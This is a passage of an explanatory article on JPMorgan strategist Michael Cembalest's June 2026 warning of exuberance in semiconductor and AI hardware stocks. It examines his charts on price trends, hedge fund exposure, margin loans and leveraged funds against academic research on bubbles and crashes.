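# JPMorgan's June 2026 warning signs of exuberance in semiconductor and AI hardware stocks

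## What JPMorgan published in June 2026 and the rally it described

In the spring of 2026, shares of companies that make chips and hardware for artificial intelligence (AI) rose so fast that people at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, began to warn publicly of "exuberance". The word means optimism that pushes prices well above what companies' earnings can justify. The most detailed warning is a single page of Michael Cembalest's *Semiquincententacles* (2026), a report released on 23 June. (The report itself gives only the month, and its newest figures are from 22 June.) Cembalest is chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, the part of the bank that invests clients' money.

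Most of J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Semiquincententacles* is not about chip shares. According to its web page, the report is a special edition of Eye on the Market, which Cembalest has written since 2005. The title combines "semiquincentennial", the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence, with the tentacles of an octopus. Over 42 pages, Cembalest argues that the United States still has a tight grip on world markets, with sections on the dollar, foreign capital, Taiwan, the courts and new share listings. The AI charts are in a section whose main point is that US companies earn more on their assets than foreign ones do. The introduction lists the federal debt, inflation, a less predictable rule of law and cuts to science as the biggest medium-term worries for investors in US assets, and does not include AI share prices.

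### Six charts, and four indicators without one

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and a company's market value is its share price times its number of shares. An index combines the prices of many shares, usually giving larger companies more weight. The S&P 500 covers 500 large US companies, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, or SOX, covers US-listed chip companies. The KOSPI is the main index of the Korean stock exchange. Two memory chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, dominated it in 2026.

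Page 10 of the report has six charts, which draw on four outside sources.

| What the chart tracks | Unit and span | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the SOX from its 200-day average | Per cent, since 1995 | Bloomberg and J.P. Morgan, 15 June 2026 |
| Hedge funds' net exposure to chip and hardware shares | Share of their total net exposure worldwide, since 2016 | Morgan Stanley, May 2026 |
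| Margin loans in Korea | Trillions of won, since 2010 | Korea Financial Investment Association and J.P. Morgan, 5 June 2026 |
| Premiums on options on chip shares | Daily average for each month, as a multiple of the 2020 average | Bloomberg and Citadel Securities, 28 May 2026 |
| Assets in leveraged exchange-traded funds | Billions of dollars, technology and other sectors, since 2021 | Bloomberg and Citadel Securities, 18 May 2026 |
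| Trading that leveraged chip funds must do | Billions of dollars for each 1% move in the S&P 500, since January 2024 | Morgan Stanley, May 2026 |

The 200-day average is the mean closing price over the last 200 trading days, a little over nine months. Traders use it as a rough measure of trend. An index far above it has risen sharply during that period.

A hedge fund is a private fund, open to institutions and wealthy people, that can borrow heavily and bet on prices rising or falling. To bet on a fall, it borrows a share and sells it, then profits if it can buy the share back for less. Net exposure is the value of a fund's bets on rising prices minus its bets on falling prices. Gross exposure is the sum of the two. A fund with $150 million on rises and $100 million on falls has a net exposure of $50 million and a gross exposure of $250 million. Morgan Stanley can draw a chart of this kind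 because it is a prime broker, a bank that lends to hedge funds and holds their positions, so it knows what its clients own in total.

A margin loan is money that a broker lends a client to buy shares, with the shares as security. Suppose a Korean investor puts 50 million won of savings and 50 million won of borrowed money into SK Hynix. If the price falls 20%, the holding is worth 80 million won. The investor still owes 50 million, so their own stake has fallen from 50 million to 30 million, a loss of 40%. If the holding's value falls too close to the size of the loan, the broker sells the shares, even without the client's consent. This forced sale pushes the price down a little more, which can trigger a forced sale of another borrower's shares. Investors who sell voluntarily to reduce their debt are deleveraging, which has a similar effect on prices.

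An option is the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) a share at a fixed price up to a set date. The buyer pays a premium for that right. For example, if a share trades at $100, someone might pay $3 for the right to buy it at $110. The option will be worth $10 if the share is at $120 on the final date, and nothing if it is below $110. Options therefore let people make large bets with small sums, which is much of their appeal to retail investors (private individuals who trade on their own account).

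The last two charts concern exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Most hold the shares in an index. A leveraged ETF is designed to return a multiple, usually two or three times, of the daily return of an index or a single share. To maintain that multiple, the provider has to buy after a rise and sell after a fall, near the end of each day. Cembalest calls this "very wonky but worth understanding" because it amplifies moves already under way. According to the Morgan Stanley estimate on the page, the effect of leveraged chip funds on world share markets had grown fivefold since early 2024.

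Four of the six charts listed in the table end in May, and the Korean one ends on 5 June, the day chip shares had their first big fall of the summer. Only the SOX chart continues past that date. A client who opened the report on 23 June therefore mostly saw the market as it was three or four weeks earlier, and could not tell how much of the hedge funds' position remained.

Below the charted signals, Cembalest lists four more that he describes as "also flashing red". The first is market breadth, the extent to which many shares take part in a rise. It was very low, so a few companies accounted for most of the gain. The second is the share of total market value in companies with a high price-to-sales ratio, which is market value divided by annual revenue. The third is a collapse in put/call premiums. Investors buy puts to protect themselves, so a fall in the price of puts relative to calls suggests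 that few people were paying for protection. The fourth is margin debt as a percentage of M2, a broad measure of the money supply that includes cash and most bank deposits. He gives no figure, date or threshold for any of the four.

### What Cembalest claimed and what the press made of it

The page's text is a heading and four bullet points, in which Cembalest writes that chip shares have broken "levels last seen during the dot-com boom" and that the other measures are "rising sharply". He does not predict when a crash might come or how far prices might fall, and he recommends no trade. He also does not say how often similar readings came before a fall in the past, or how often prices kept rising, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the charts.

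The six charts also don't establish exuberance, which is a claim about prices relative to earnings, because none of them includes earnings. One shows how fast prices had risen. The rest cover who had bought, how much borrowed money they had used, and what those buyers or their funds would have to do if prices fell. Such charts can show that a fall would probably lead to more selling, but not that Samsung or Nvidia was worth less than its price. The price-to-sales measure, which has no chart, is the only evidence on the page that comes close to addressing valuation, and profits would be a better test than sales.

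The most widely repeated figure comes from the page's introductory sentence, in which Cembalest credits a basket of 42 AI-related companies in the S&P 500 with 65–80% of the index's returns, profits and capital spending since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market* gave this as 65 to 80 percent of the index's "profits, revenues, and investments". Revenues are what companies take in from customers, whereas the dispute is about returns, which are what shareholders gain from higher prices and dividends. The error also leaves out the comparison between returns and profits. If the 42 companies supplied roughly the same large share of both, the figure shows how much of the market depends on AI, but does not by itself suggest that prices rose faster than profits.

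"Red flags" is The Decoder's phrase, but it is fairly close to the "flashing red" on JPMorgan's page. The Decoder also reports that hedge funds are more heavily invested in chip shares "than ever before", but the chart begins around 2016, so it cannot support that claim.

In the podcast edition of *Semiquincententacles*, Cembalest says the SOX chart gave him an "acid flashback" to 2000 and that a large rise in Korean margin loans always gives him a nightmare. He covers both briefly before turning to what worries him more, the dependence of the whole AI business on a few companies. Two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for about half of the roughly $2 trillion in orders on the big cloud companies' books. On the client webcast a day after publication, he said the possible switch by businesses to cheaper AI models was probably the most important thing to watch over the next 12 to 18 months.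 That concern is about future revenue and doesn't depend on whether investors have borrowed to buy shares.

According to a 9 June briefing by the futures broker Cannon Trading (2026), he still favoured high-quality companies but was wary about whether the cloud companies would earn a decent return on $1.3 trillion of capital spending and research. He does not seem to have been telling clients to sell.

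### Who speaks for JPMorgan

The Decoder wrote "J.P. Morgan warns", and the page owes much of its force to the bank's name. But several parts of JPMorgan publish views on markets without first agreeing on a common position. According to the small print at the end of Cembalest's report, the views are his own judgment, other areas of the bank may differ, and the material "in no way constitutes J.P. Morgan Research".

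On 16 June, J.P. Morgan Research, whose analysts write about companies, bonds and markets for the bank's institutional clients, published Tarek Hamid's note "AI Capex 2.0: If You Build It, They Will Finance It". Cembalest cites it as evidence that the cloud companies' own chips are becoming cheaper to run than Nvidia's. In July, *AI投资进入“精耕时代”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, summarised another research note that was closer in tone to Cembalest. The analysts judged that chip and memory shares had outperformed those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google by an unsustainable margin, although the bank stayed positive on AI infrastructure over the long run.

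According to figures that Cannon Trading attributes to JPMorgan, net sales of share futures (contracts to buy or sell shares at a later date) were about $21 billion in the week of the early-June fall. Money flowed into ETFs that same week, and these figures suggest there were still plenty of buyers.

The sharpest contrast came from Cembalest's own division. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Economic Update* (2026) said on 22 June that "solid fundamentals should allow U.S. markets to continue to grind higher". The division's mid-year outlook, by the strategists David Kelly and Gabriela Santos, treated AI as both the force behind growth and a concentration risk, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *AI Is the Economy Now. Everything Else Is Noise*. Strictly speaking, these positions are compatible, since a crowded market can keep rising for a long time. But a client who read only the *Economic Update*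 would have come away with a quite different idea of what to do next than one who read only page 10.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told Bloomberg Television on 21 May that there might be "too much exuberance" in markets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon sees ‘exuberance’ in markets*, traces the word to a December 1996 speech by Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, who asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had inflated prices. Share prices dipped after the speech but then climbed for several more years before the dot-com crash, so anyone who sold in response missed most of the gains.

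### The rally from March to June 2026

US shares hit a low in March, in the weeks after the Iran war began, and then rose sharply. The S&P 500 gained 19% over nine weeks and a large US technology stock fund gained 47%, according to figures quoted by Cannon Trading. Even after losses in June, the S&P 500 was up nearly 15% for the second quarter, according to *Economic outlook*, published by Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank.

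Until March, shares of financially solid companies ("quality") and shares with the strongest recent gains in price and earnings ("momentum") had moved more or less together. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Weekly Market Recap* (2026) notes that momentum shares did much better after the low. Investors were paying high prices for shares that had already risen, although strong earnings were part of the appeal.

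Memory chips led the rally. The processors that run AI models need very fast memory close by, known as high-bandwidth memory, and its leading suppliers are Korean and American. Cembalest reports that CXMT, the largest Chinese producer of ordinary memory, had devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafer starts to high-bandwidth memory, and he expects its quality to trail. Because there were so few suppliers and every cloud company was building data centres at once, memory makers could raise their prices, and investors bid up their shares. On 10 July, SK Hynix shares were still up more than 200% for the year, despite having fallen more than 20% from their all-time high in June, according to 金融界. So the June high must have been at least about 3.75 times the price at the start of January.

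Korea's stock market led the world because two memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its index. Emerging markets as a group had also beaten the United States since the start of 2025, and Cembalest attributes much of that lead to those two companies and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC.

The rally first broke on Friday 5 June, when the SOX fell 10.3%, its biggest one-day drop since the Covid pandemic, according to Syz Group's *#GlobalMarkets Weekly Wrap-Up* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, a broad, technology-heavy US index, lost about 4%, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Wall Street Closes Lower; Nasdaq Drops 4% Amid Chip Stock Selloff* (2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has far fewer chip companies, lost only 1.33%. The day ended a run of nine weekly gains on Wall Street, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips slide* (2026).

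Ordinary news set off the fall. US employers had added about twice as many jobs in May as economists expected, and investors took this to mean that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, might raise interest rates. Higher rates do the most harm to shares whose prices depend on profits many years away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*, recounts that Broadcom, a large designer of AI chips, had also just given a weak forecast. Hopes of peace in the Middle East were fading as well. It is harder to establish whether crowded positions made the fall worse. Zhang (2026), in *How the AI trade is stirring dotcom-era jitters across global markets*, lists crowding among the triggers. Chip shares fell 10% while the Dow fell 1%, which is consistent with crowding but equally consistent with investors simply changing their minds about chip makers.

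The signs of borrowed money were more direct in Korea. In the week to 5 June, the Korean market fell 5.3% by the measure in Syz Group's *Fast food for thought* (2026), the most of any major market. By 11 June the KOSPI was more than 10% below its record, which Zhang attributes to foreign selling and to local investors unwinding leveraged bets. Cembalest was not alone or early in seeing warning signs. Zhang also reports that seven of Bank of America's ten indicators of market stress had been triggered by 11 June, about the average before long declines since 1990.

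By the middle of the month stocks were rising again. The 20 June edition of Syz Group's *#GlobalMarkets Weekly Wrap-Up* (2026) mentions a "squeeze", a sharp rise that forces investors who had bet on a fall to buy, and reports that seven of the largest US technology companies outperformed the rest of the S&P 500 that week. The gains came even though nine of 19 Federal Reserve officials had just projected a rate rise for 2026, up from none in March. But on 23 June, the day of Cembalest's report, the Nasdaq fell 2.2% (Wellington Shields, 2026). Ehsan's *A Top Strategist Says the AI Trade Is Cooling* (2026) reports that the KOSPI lost nearly 10% the same day, which the Korean press called a "Black Tuesday".

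## Chip share prices compared with their 200-day average

Cembalest's first chart, the one that reminded him of 2000, tracks how far the SOX stood from its 200-day average. Traders call such a measure a "technical", because it uses market prices and ignores what companies earn. The calculation is simple:

distance = (price ÷ 200-day average) − 1

Suppose a share trades at 100 for 150 days and then rises by the same amount every day, reaching 170 on day 200. The average of those 200 prices is about 109, so the share stands about 56% above it. If the share then stays at 170 for another 50 days, 50 prices of 170 replace 50 of the prices of 100 in the average. The average rises to about 126 and the gap shrinks to about 34%, although the price has not fallen. The gap reaches zero once the share has stayed at 170 for 200 days.

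If the share instead takes all 200 days to climb from 100 to 170, the gain is still 70%, but the share ends up only 26% above its average. The distance depends heavily on how recent and how fast the rise was. It also gives a rough idea of how far a share could fall. A share 56% above its average would have to lose about 36% to return to it in a single drop.

### The readings of 1995, 2000 and 2026

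On 11 May 2026 the SOX was 57% above its 200-day average, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives. John Kolovos, chief technical strategist at the research firm Macro Risk Advisors, found that the gap had been that wide only two other times since 1990, in 1995 and 2000. The rise was also narrow, with about 97% of SOX shares above their own 200-day averages but only 53% of S&P 500 shares, down from 58% a week earlier. These percentages measure the low market breadth that Cembalest mentioned without giving a figure.

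The evidence for June is poorer, because Cembalest gives no exact reading for his chart. The best substitute is the iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX), which holds a slightly different set of chip shares. It was 62% above its 200-day average on 8 May, according to Real Investment Advice's *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already*. A trading blog's post, *SOXX* (2026), gives a peak of $618.84 on 3 June and a 200-day average of $341.46, which would put the fund about 81% above its average. A blog is a weak source, but the number is plausible because the May figures imply an average of about $315, and four weeks of much higher prices could well have raised it to $341.

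Reuters, in an article carried by Inside Retail, reported on a second technical, the relative strength index. It compares recent gains with recent losses, usually over 14 days or 14 weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

relative strength index = 100 − 100 ÷ (1 + average gain ÷ average loss)

Traders usually call a reading above 70 "overbought", meaning that the price has risen so steadily that a fall may be due. In the first half of May, the weekly reading for the SOX reached 85.5, the highest since the peak of the technology bubble in March 2000. A reading of 85.5 means that gains were about six times losses.

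This score and the 57% gap come from the same few months of prices, and any fast, steady rise will push both up, so neither independently confirms the other. The score can also be high when the gap is much smaller. For example, an index that gained 1% every week would score 100 because it had no losses, but it would be only about 21% above its 200-day average.

Kolovos says both earlier readings came before declines in the stock market. That understates what followed the 2000 reading. The SOX peaked above 1,300 in March of that year, and at the end of November 2008, during another crisis, it stood at 198.24, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Real Investment Advice notes that Cisco, a networking equipment maker and one of the favourite shares of the dot-com boom, did not regain its March 2000 peak until 10 December 2025, although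 its revenues had nearly quintupled in the meantime.

The 1995 case is much less alarming. Chip shares fell hard over the following year, but the wider market had no lasting decline, and most of the 1990s boom was still to come. Selling chip shares in 1995 worked well for a while, but leaving the stock market altogether because of the reading was an expensive mistake.

In 2026 the 57% reading came six weeks before the peak. Inside Retail reported that by mid-May the SOX had risen 64% since the end of March. By 30 June it was up 87.8% for the quarter, the largest quarterly gain in records going back to 1994, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). Anyone who sold when the comparisons with 2000 first appeared missed a further rise of roughly 15%.

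The index reached its record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June, the day before Cembalest's report. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, reports that it closed at 9,362.48 on 4 December, about 36% lower. That was about a quarter below its mid-May level and 7% below its close on 23 April, the first day it finished above 10,000. The index rose another 15% in the six weeks between the May warnings and its peak, but by December an investor who had sold as soon as the warnings came out was much better off than one who had held.

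### Overshooting or catching up

A share price can rise far above its average because people buy shares that have already risen. Jack Ablin, chief investment officer at Cresset Capital, told Reuters that his firm would hold chip shares "even if they get expensive" as long as they had positive momentum. That rule is sensible for one firm, but if a lot of money is invested this way, buying leads to more buying, and the price can rise well beyond what the companies' prospects justify. Once momentum fades, everyone following the rule would sell at about the same time.

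Or the price may be rising because investors are slow to react to good news. Suppose a memory maker signs contracts that double its expected profits for years to come. If investors only gradually come to believe this, the share price will climb for months and stay far above its 200-day average without the share ever being too expensive.

An investor can't use the distance from the average to tell these two cases apart, because the same prices produce the same number whatever the reason for them. Prospects did change in 2026. According to Inside Retail, analysts expected the chip companies in the S&P 500 to increase their earnings by about 95% that year, up from 62% in January, though this doesn't establish whether the prices were justified.

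There is good evidence that slow reaction is common. Avramov, Kaplanski and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *Stock Return Predictability*, studied 8,367 US companies between 1977 and 2015. For each share they divided the average price of the last 21 trading days by the average of the last 200. This ratio is slightly less sensitive than Cembalest's measure, so the share that rose from 100 to 170 would be 43% above its average instead of 56%. Every month they ranked the shares by this ratio and split them into ten groups.

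The group of shares furthest above their average did best, which suggests that being far above it is not a danger sign for a typical share. These shares returned 1.92% in the following month, against 0.84% for the bottom group, and their lead showed no sign of reversing even after two years. The published version, *Moving average distance as a predictor of equity returns* (Avramov, Kaplanski and Subrahmanyam, 2021), estimates that buying the top group and betting against the bottom one earned about 9% a year, after adjusting for other known sources of return.

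The proposed explanation is anchoring, the habit of relying too heavily on a number that happens to be at hand. Investors treat the recent average as a sensible price, so they react too little to good news that should push the price further from it, and the price catches up later. In a test of this idea, shares already far above their average drifted upwards more after unexpectedly good earnings reports than shares far below it. Anchoring would predict this, because good news takes the first group further from the average and brings the second group back towards it.

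The result also holds for industries and whole markets. Holding one when it was above its average, and safe government debt otherwise, returned more than the strategy's risk would explain. Abudy, Kaplanski and Mugerman (2024) found the same for national share indices in *Market timing with moving average distance*, again without a later reversal. Their sample was 92 indices from 1980 to 2020, according to CXO Advisory's *Distance Between Fast and Slow Price SMAs and Country Stock Index Returns* (2024).

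Ko, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Short-Term Moving Average Distance and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, instead measured distance from a 10-day average and concluded that investors overreact to striking price moves. Investors may overreact to price moves over two weeks while underreacting to those over nine months.

 

When Avramov and colleagues tested whole markets and industries, they counted an index as far above its average when the gap was 2.5% or 5%. The SOX's gap was 57%. A rule that holds on average across thousands of ordinary cases may fail in the most extreme one. But the research does undermine the assumption, behind much of the commentary in May, that a price far above its average must fall back to it.

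### How often steep rises end in a crash

The most useful evidence on extreme cases comes from *Bubbles for Fama*, by Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017). The title refers to Eugene Fama, a Nobel-winning economist who argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles in advance. The three economists sorted US companies into 48 industries, using share prices from 1926 to March 2014. They looked for every industry that had gained at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump.

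They found 40 such run-ups. Their definition of a crash is a fall of 40% or more that takes place within the next two years. By that definition 21 of the run-ups crashed and 19 did not. As a check, they repeated the exercise with foreign data from 1985 onwards and found 107 run-ups in 31 countries, of which 53 crashed. The crash rate rose with the size of the run-up:

| Gain over two years, in itself and relative to the market | Crash rate, US industries | Crash rate, foreign sectors |
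|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Yet Fama was right about average returns. After a 100% run-up, US industries gained 7% on average over the next year and nothing over two years, roughly in line with the market. The industries that crashed lost 42% over two years, while the others gained 46%. Even those that crashed usually kept rising first, by another 30% on average, and peaked about five or six months after they qualified as a run-up. German technology shares qualified in March 1998, 23 months before they peaked.

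The SOX very probably belongs in the table's 100% row. *Semiconductors vs. S&P 500* (Speck, 2026) reports that the index had gained 177.73% in a year by about 11 June. But the study behind the table uses two-year gains and also compares them with the market, and Speck's year began soon after the slump of April 2025, which makes the gain look larger. The 150% row, with its 80% crash rate, is harder to justify, and it contains only 15 US cases.

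By the end of November, the SOX had not quite met the study's definition of a crash, a 40% fall based on month-end prices. It was 35.5% below its month-end record and would have to end a month below about 8,780 to reach 40%. But it had already lost 20.6% in July, and in 17 of the study's 21 US crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

Greenwood and colleagues also asked what set the crashes apart from the rises that continued. The features that helped most were these:

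- The rise had accelerated, with more of the two-year gain coming in the second year.
- The industry's shares had become more volatile over the past year, compared with other shares.
- Younger companies had risen more than older ones.
- More companies had issued new shares.
- The whole market was expensive relative to its past earnings.

Heavy trading did not help identify which price rises would continue, because it was just as common in those that did. Sales growth did not help in the US data either, because nearly all of these industries were growing fast. With 11 features and only 40 cases, some features would look useful by chance, but acceleration remained statistically significant even under the strictest correction for this.

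Acceleration was clear in 2026, when the index had its best quarter on record at the end of a long rise. It is also the feature closest to Cembalest's chart, since a fast recent rise puts a price far above its 200-day average. Volatility had increased too. An index of chip shares' implied volatility, which is derived from option prices, was up 83% for the year, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks’ Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026). In June, the SOX closed up or down by less than 1% only once. Neither figure is quite the study's measure, which ranks shares by their actual daily swings, but both are consistent with an increase in it.

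The spring's biggest gainers included Micron, AMD and Intel, which have all been publicly traded for decades. This differs from the dot-com boom, when much of the excitement was about newly founded companies.

### Why other research finds fewer crashes

In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) studied 42 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014 and found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at any other time. He estimated that a market that had doubled had about a 10% chance of giving back its gains. The investment firm Alpha Architect (2016) quotes his finding that, over the five years after doubling, 26.39% of markets doubled again and 15.28% halved.

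Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies count different things. If an index doubles from 100 to 200, climbs to 300 and then drops to 170, Greenwood and colleagues would record a crash, because it has lost 43% from its peak. Goetzmann would not count it as having given back its gains, because it is still far above 100. The SOX was in a similar position in December. It had lost about 70% of what it gained between New Year and 22 June but was still up by almost a third for the year.

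National markets also contain many industries, so a collapse in one of them may barely affect the national index. The industry figures are therefore a better guide for someone who holds mostly chip shares, while Goetzmann's are more relevant to someone with a broad index fund. A Korean index fund is arguably closer to an investment in a single industry, because two chip makers dominate the index.

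Goetzmann also points out that people remember the booms that ended badly and forget the rest, so a list of famous bubbles makes a crash look inevitable. Real Investment Advice's article, for example, warns that steep rises "almost never end politely" and cites Cisco, oil, silver and a technology fund that peaked in 2021, all well known because they collapsed. Such lists omit US health-care shares. Greenwood and colleagues note that these more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year on average for another three years.

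The comparison with 1995 and 2000 has the same weakness, with even fewer cases. If a fall and a rise were equally likely after a 57% gap, there would still be a 25% chance of seeing two falls out of two. By the usual 95% standard, two out of two is compatible with a true rate of falls as low as 22%. Counting 2026 as a third fall raises that minimum only to 37%.

The threshold is also a problem. Kolovos used 57% because the index was that far above its average that week, and a lower cut-off would include more episodes, some of which may have ended well. The phrase "preceded declines" also doesn't specify how large the declines were or how soon they came, and given enough time every high reading precedes a decline. The two cases show that a gap this wide is very rare and that one of the worst crashes in the history of chip shares followed one, but they can't be used to estimate a probability.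 The 53% from the industry study is a better starting point, even though several of its 40 cases come from the same two booms, in the 1920s and the 1990s.

### The case against betting on a fall

Few of the strategists who thought chip shares looked stretched in May recommended betting against them. Chris Verrone of the research firm Strategas called the shares "silly" and in some cases more extreme than in 1999, but he advised investors to protect their positions and watch them closely. Kolovos warned that selling just because shares looked overbought could mean missing large gains. Steve Edwards of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management said of the relative strength index, "When something is overbought, it can stay overbought for some time."

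Alexander Altmann, who leads tactical share strategies at Barclays, saw too little euphoria to suggest that the rally was over. He said that shorting a large chip fund (betting that its price would fall) seemed to him "a career-limiting move". The investor Michael Burry, by contrast, was betting on a fall by holding puts on the SOXX fund.

The industry study supports Altmann on timing. Greenwood and colleagues found that investors who sold an industry's shares after a run-up had virtually no chance of beating the market over one year, even using the other warning signs. Selling did improve returns over two years or more, particularly for investors who moved into safe government debt instead of other shares, because the whole market tended to do badly when an industry crashed.

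A short seller also has less time than someone selling shares they own, because a short seller who is early has to cover a growing loss or give up the position, rather than just miss a gain. Based on the SOX, a short position in chip shares opened in mid-May would have been down roughly 15% at the end of June but up about 25% by early December, if the short seller had been able to hold it.

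## Hedge funds' exposure to chip and hardware stocks

Cembalest's second chart, from Morgan Stanley, shows the percentage of hedge funds' net exposure that was in chip and hardware companies. Cembalest gives no figures, but the chart's scale runs to 40%, so the last point was probably above 30%.

### How a prime broker compiles the figure

Prime brokers settle hedge funds' trades as well as lending to them, so they learn of a client's purchase almost as soon as it happens. Vincent Lin, co-head of the team that analyses this information at Goldman Sachs, described the process in a Goldman Sachs podcast on 22 July 2026. Morgan Stanley has a similar view of its own clients. The charted figure combines their bets on rising prices (longs) and on falling prices (shorts):

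chip share = (chip longs − chip shorts) ÷ (all longs − all shorts)

If clients own $30 billion of chip shares and have shorted $10 billion, their net exposure to chips is $20 billion. If they own $250 billion of shares in total and have shorted $150 billion, their total net exposure is $100 billion, and chips account for 20% of it.

No bank has data on every hedge fund's positions, and large funds usually have several prime brokers. A fund may own Nvidia through one and bet against Intel through another, so each bank will record only half of the trade.

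Goldman's series covers only chip stocks. According to Lin, they made up 10% of its clients' net exposure to world stocks at the start of 2026 and as much as 24% in June, by far the highest level in its records. Both banks' series rose steeply that spring, but their levels aren't comparable because Morgan Stanley has different clients and includes other hardware makers.

Shorting other stocks can also raise chip stocks' share of net exposure, so caution about the whole market can look like enthusiasm for chips. Suppose the clients in the example short another $20 billion of S&P 500 funds as insurance. Their total net exposure falls to $80 billion and chip stocks' share of it rises to 25%, although nobody has bought any chip stocks. This assumes that the bank does not split index positions into their component stocks. Hedge funds were taking out this kind of insurance in May, when their short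 positions in US index products reached a ten-year high, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026). The effect was probably small, since clients' net exposure relative to their capital was fairly flat.

### Why exposure can rise while funds are selling

Share prices have a larger effect. If chip holdings are 20 of a net total of 100 and gain 70% while everything else is unchanged, they become 34 of 114, or about 30%. To return to 20%, the funds would have to sell 14 of the 34, about two-fifths of their chip shares. If they sold only 7, chips would still make up about 25% of the total, more than before the rally.

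This explains how Goldman could report on 22 May that its clients were taking profits in chips while their exposure stood high. Over the previous month, their net sales of US chip and chip-equipment shares had been larger than those in any other part of the US market. They were also slight net sellers for the year, although these companies were still among the most heavily bought since the start of 2025. Lin said that chip holdings had grown "mechanically" as a share of some portfolios, and that certain funds would have to sell to control their risk. The Miami Herald, reporting on Goldman's note to clients, adds that most of the selling came from cuts to existing holdings, not new bets on a fall. Lin saw "some restraint" in this activity and no euphoria.

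That is a fair objection to Cembalest's use of the hedge fund exposure chart as an example of exuberance, because a fund that sells a fifth of its chip shares during a rally is not exuberant in any ordinary sense.

Still, rising prices probably don't account for the whole increase. The SOX roughly doubled between New Year and its June peak. A 10% holding that doubled while the rest of the portfolio stayed flat would make up about 18% of the total, not 24%. Memory shares rose much faster than the SOX, which may explain part of the gap, but funds were also buying in Asia. Hedgeweek reports that in the week to 7 May, Morgan Stanley's hedge fund clients bought more shares in Korea, Japan and Taiwan than in any other week for over a decade. Goldman's finding about profit-taking covers only US companies, so funds may well have been selling Nvidia while buying SK Hynix.

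The more than 600 hedge funds in data from Hazeltree, a hedge fund software supplier, were still adding to their chip positions in May, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds upped tech and semiconductor exposure in May, says Hazeltree* (2026). Semicon Leaders Asia's *Hedge Funds Increase Exposure to Semiconductor Stocks as AI Investment Momentum Builds* (2026) reports that Hazeltree's measure of net-long positioning in SOX companies rose from 57% to 60% that month, and that Nvidia, Broadcom and Applied Materials were among the most crowded holdings. In a separate Goldman study of 1,059 hedge funds, cited by Hedge Fund Alpha, chips had a record weight among the shares that funds owned. That weight ignores short positions, and it too rises with share prices.

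The figures on borrowing are more worrying than any of these, because a fund with a lot of debt may have to sell when prices fall instead of waiting for them to recover. In May, gross leverage (gross exposure divided by a fund's own capital) was at a record among Goldman's clients. Among clients that pick individual shares to buy and to short, gross exposure was at a five-year high in early June and net exposure was at a four-year high.

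### How crowding spreads losses

A position is crowded when many investors hold it and are likely to sell it for the same reasons. In Bank of America's June survey of fund managers, 80% named owning chip shares as the most crowded trade, against 12% for the seven largest US technology companies, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The UAO Daily Brief*. The survey records managers' opinions about one another rather than their actual positions. Stronger evidence comes from Lin, who reports that as of early June, essentially all of the above-market return earned by Goldman's stock-picking clients came from companies that build AI infrastructure, even though the funds held quite different portfolios.

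To see how losses spread, suppose 50 hedge funds each have $100 million of capital, borrow another $100 million and put all $200 million into the same chip shares. Each fund limits its holdings to twice its capital.

1. Bad news cuts the price by 10%. Each fund's shares are now worth $180 million and its capital has fallen to $80 million, so its holdings are 2.25 times its capital.
2. To get back within the limit, each fund sells $20 million of shares and repays debt. Together the funds sell $1 billion at about the same time.
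3. Market makers, the firms that normally buy from sellers in a hurry, cannot tell whether the sellers know something they don't. They offer lower prices and buy smaller amounts.
4. The price falls another 3%. Each fund loses a further $4.8 million and has to sell another $4.8 million of shares.

In this example the selling soon dies out, because each round is no more than about a quarter of the size of the one before. It would continue without shrinking only if the first $1 billion of sales pushed the price down by 12.5% or more, since each fund would then have to sell at least another $20 million. The outcome depends heavily on who else is willing to buy, which exposure data doesn't show. There were plenty of buyers in May, and Lin pointed to retail investors and to asset managers who are judged against an index.

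Many hedge funds also bet against an index as insurance. When they reduce both positions at once, which traders call de-grossing, they sell chip shares and buy back the index. Chip shares can then fall sharply while the wider market barely moves.

### Value at risk and the warning of a "VaR shock"

Many funds and banks also limit their risk by volatility, the typical size of a day's price move. The usual measure is value at risk, or VaR, which is the loss that a position should exceed only on a small proportion of days, such as one in 100. If daily returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the calculation is:

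one-day VaR (99%) = 2.33 × daily volatility × size of position

Suppose a fund holds $100 million of chip shares with a daily volatility of 2%, and its VaR of about $4.7 million is the most its rules allow. If volatility doubles to 4%, the VaR of the same position doubles to about $9.3 million. The fund then has to cut the position to $50 million by selling half its shares, even if neither the share price nor its manager's opinion of the companies has changed.

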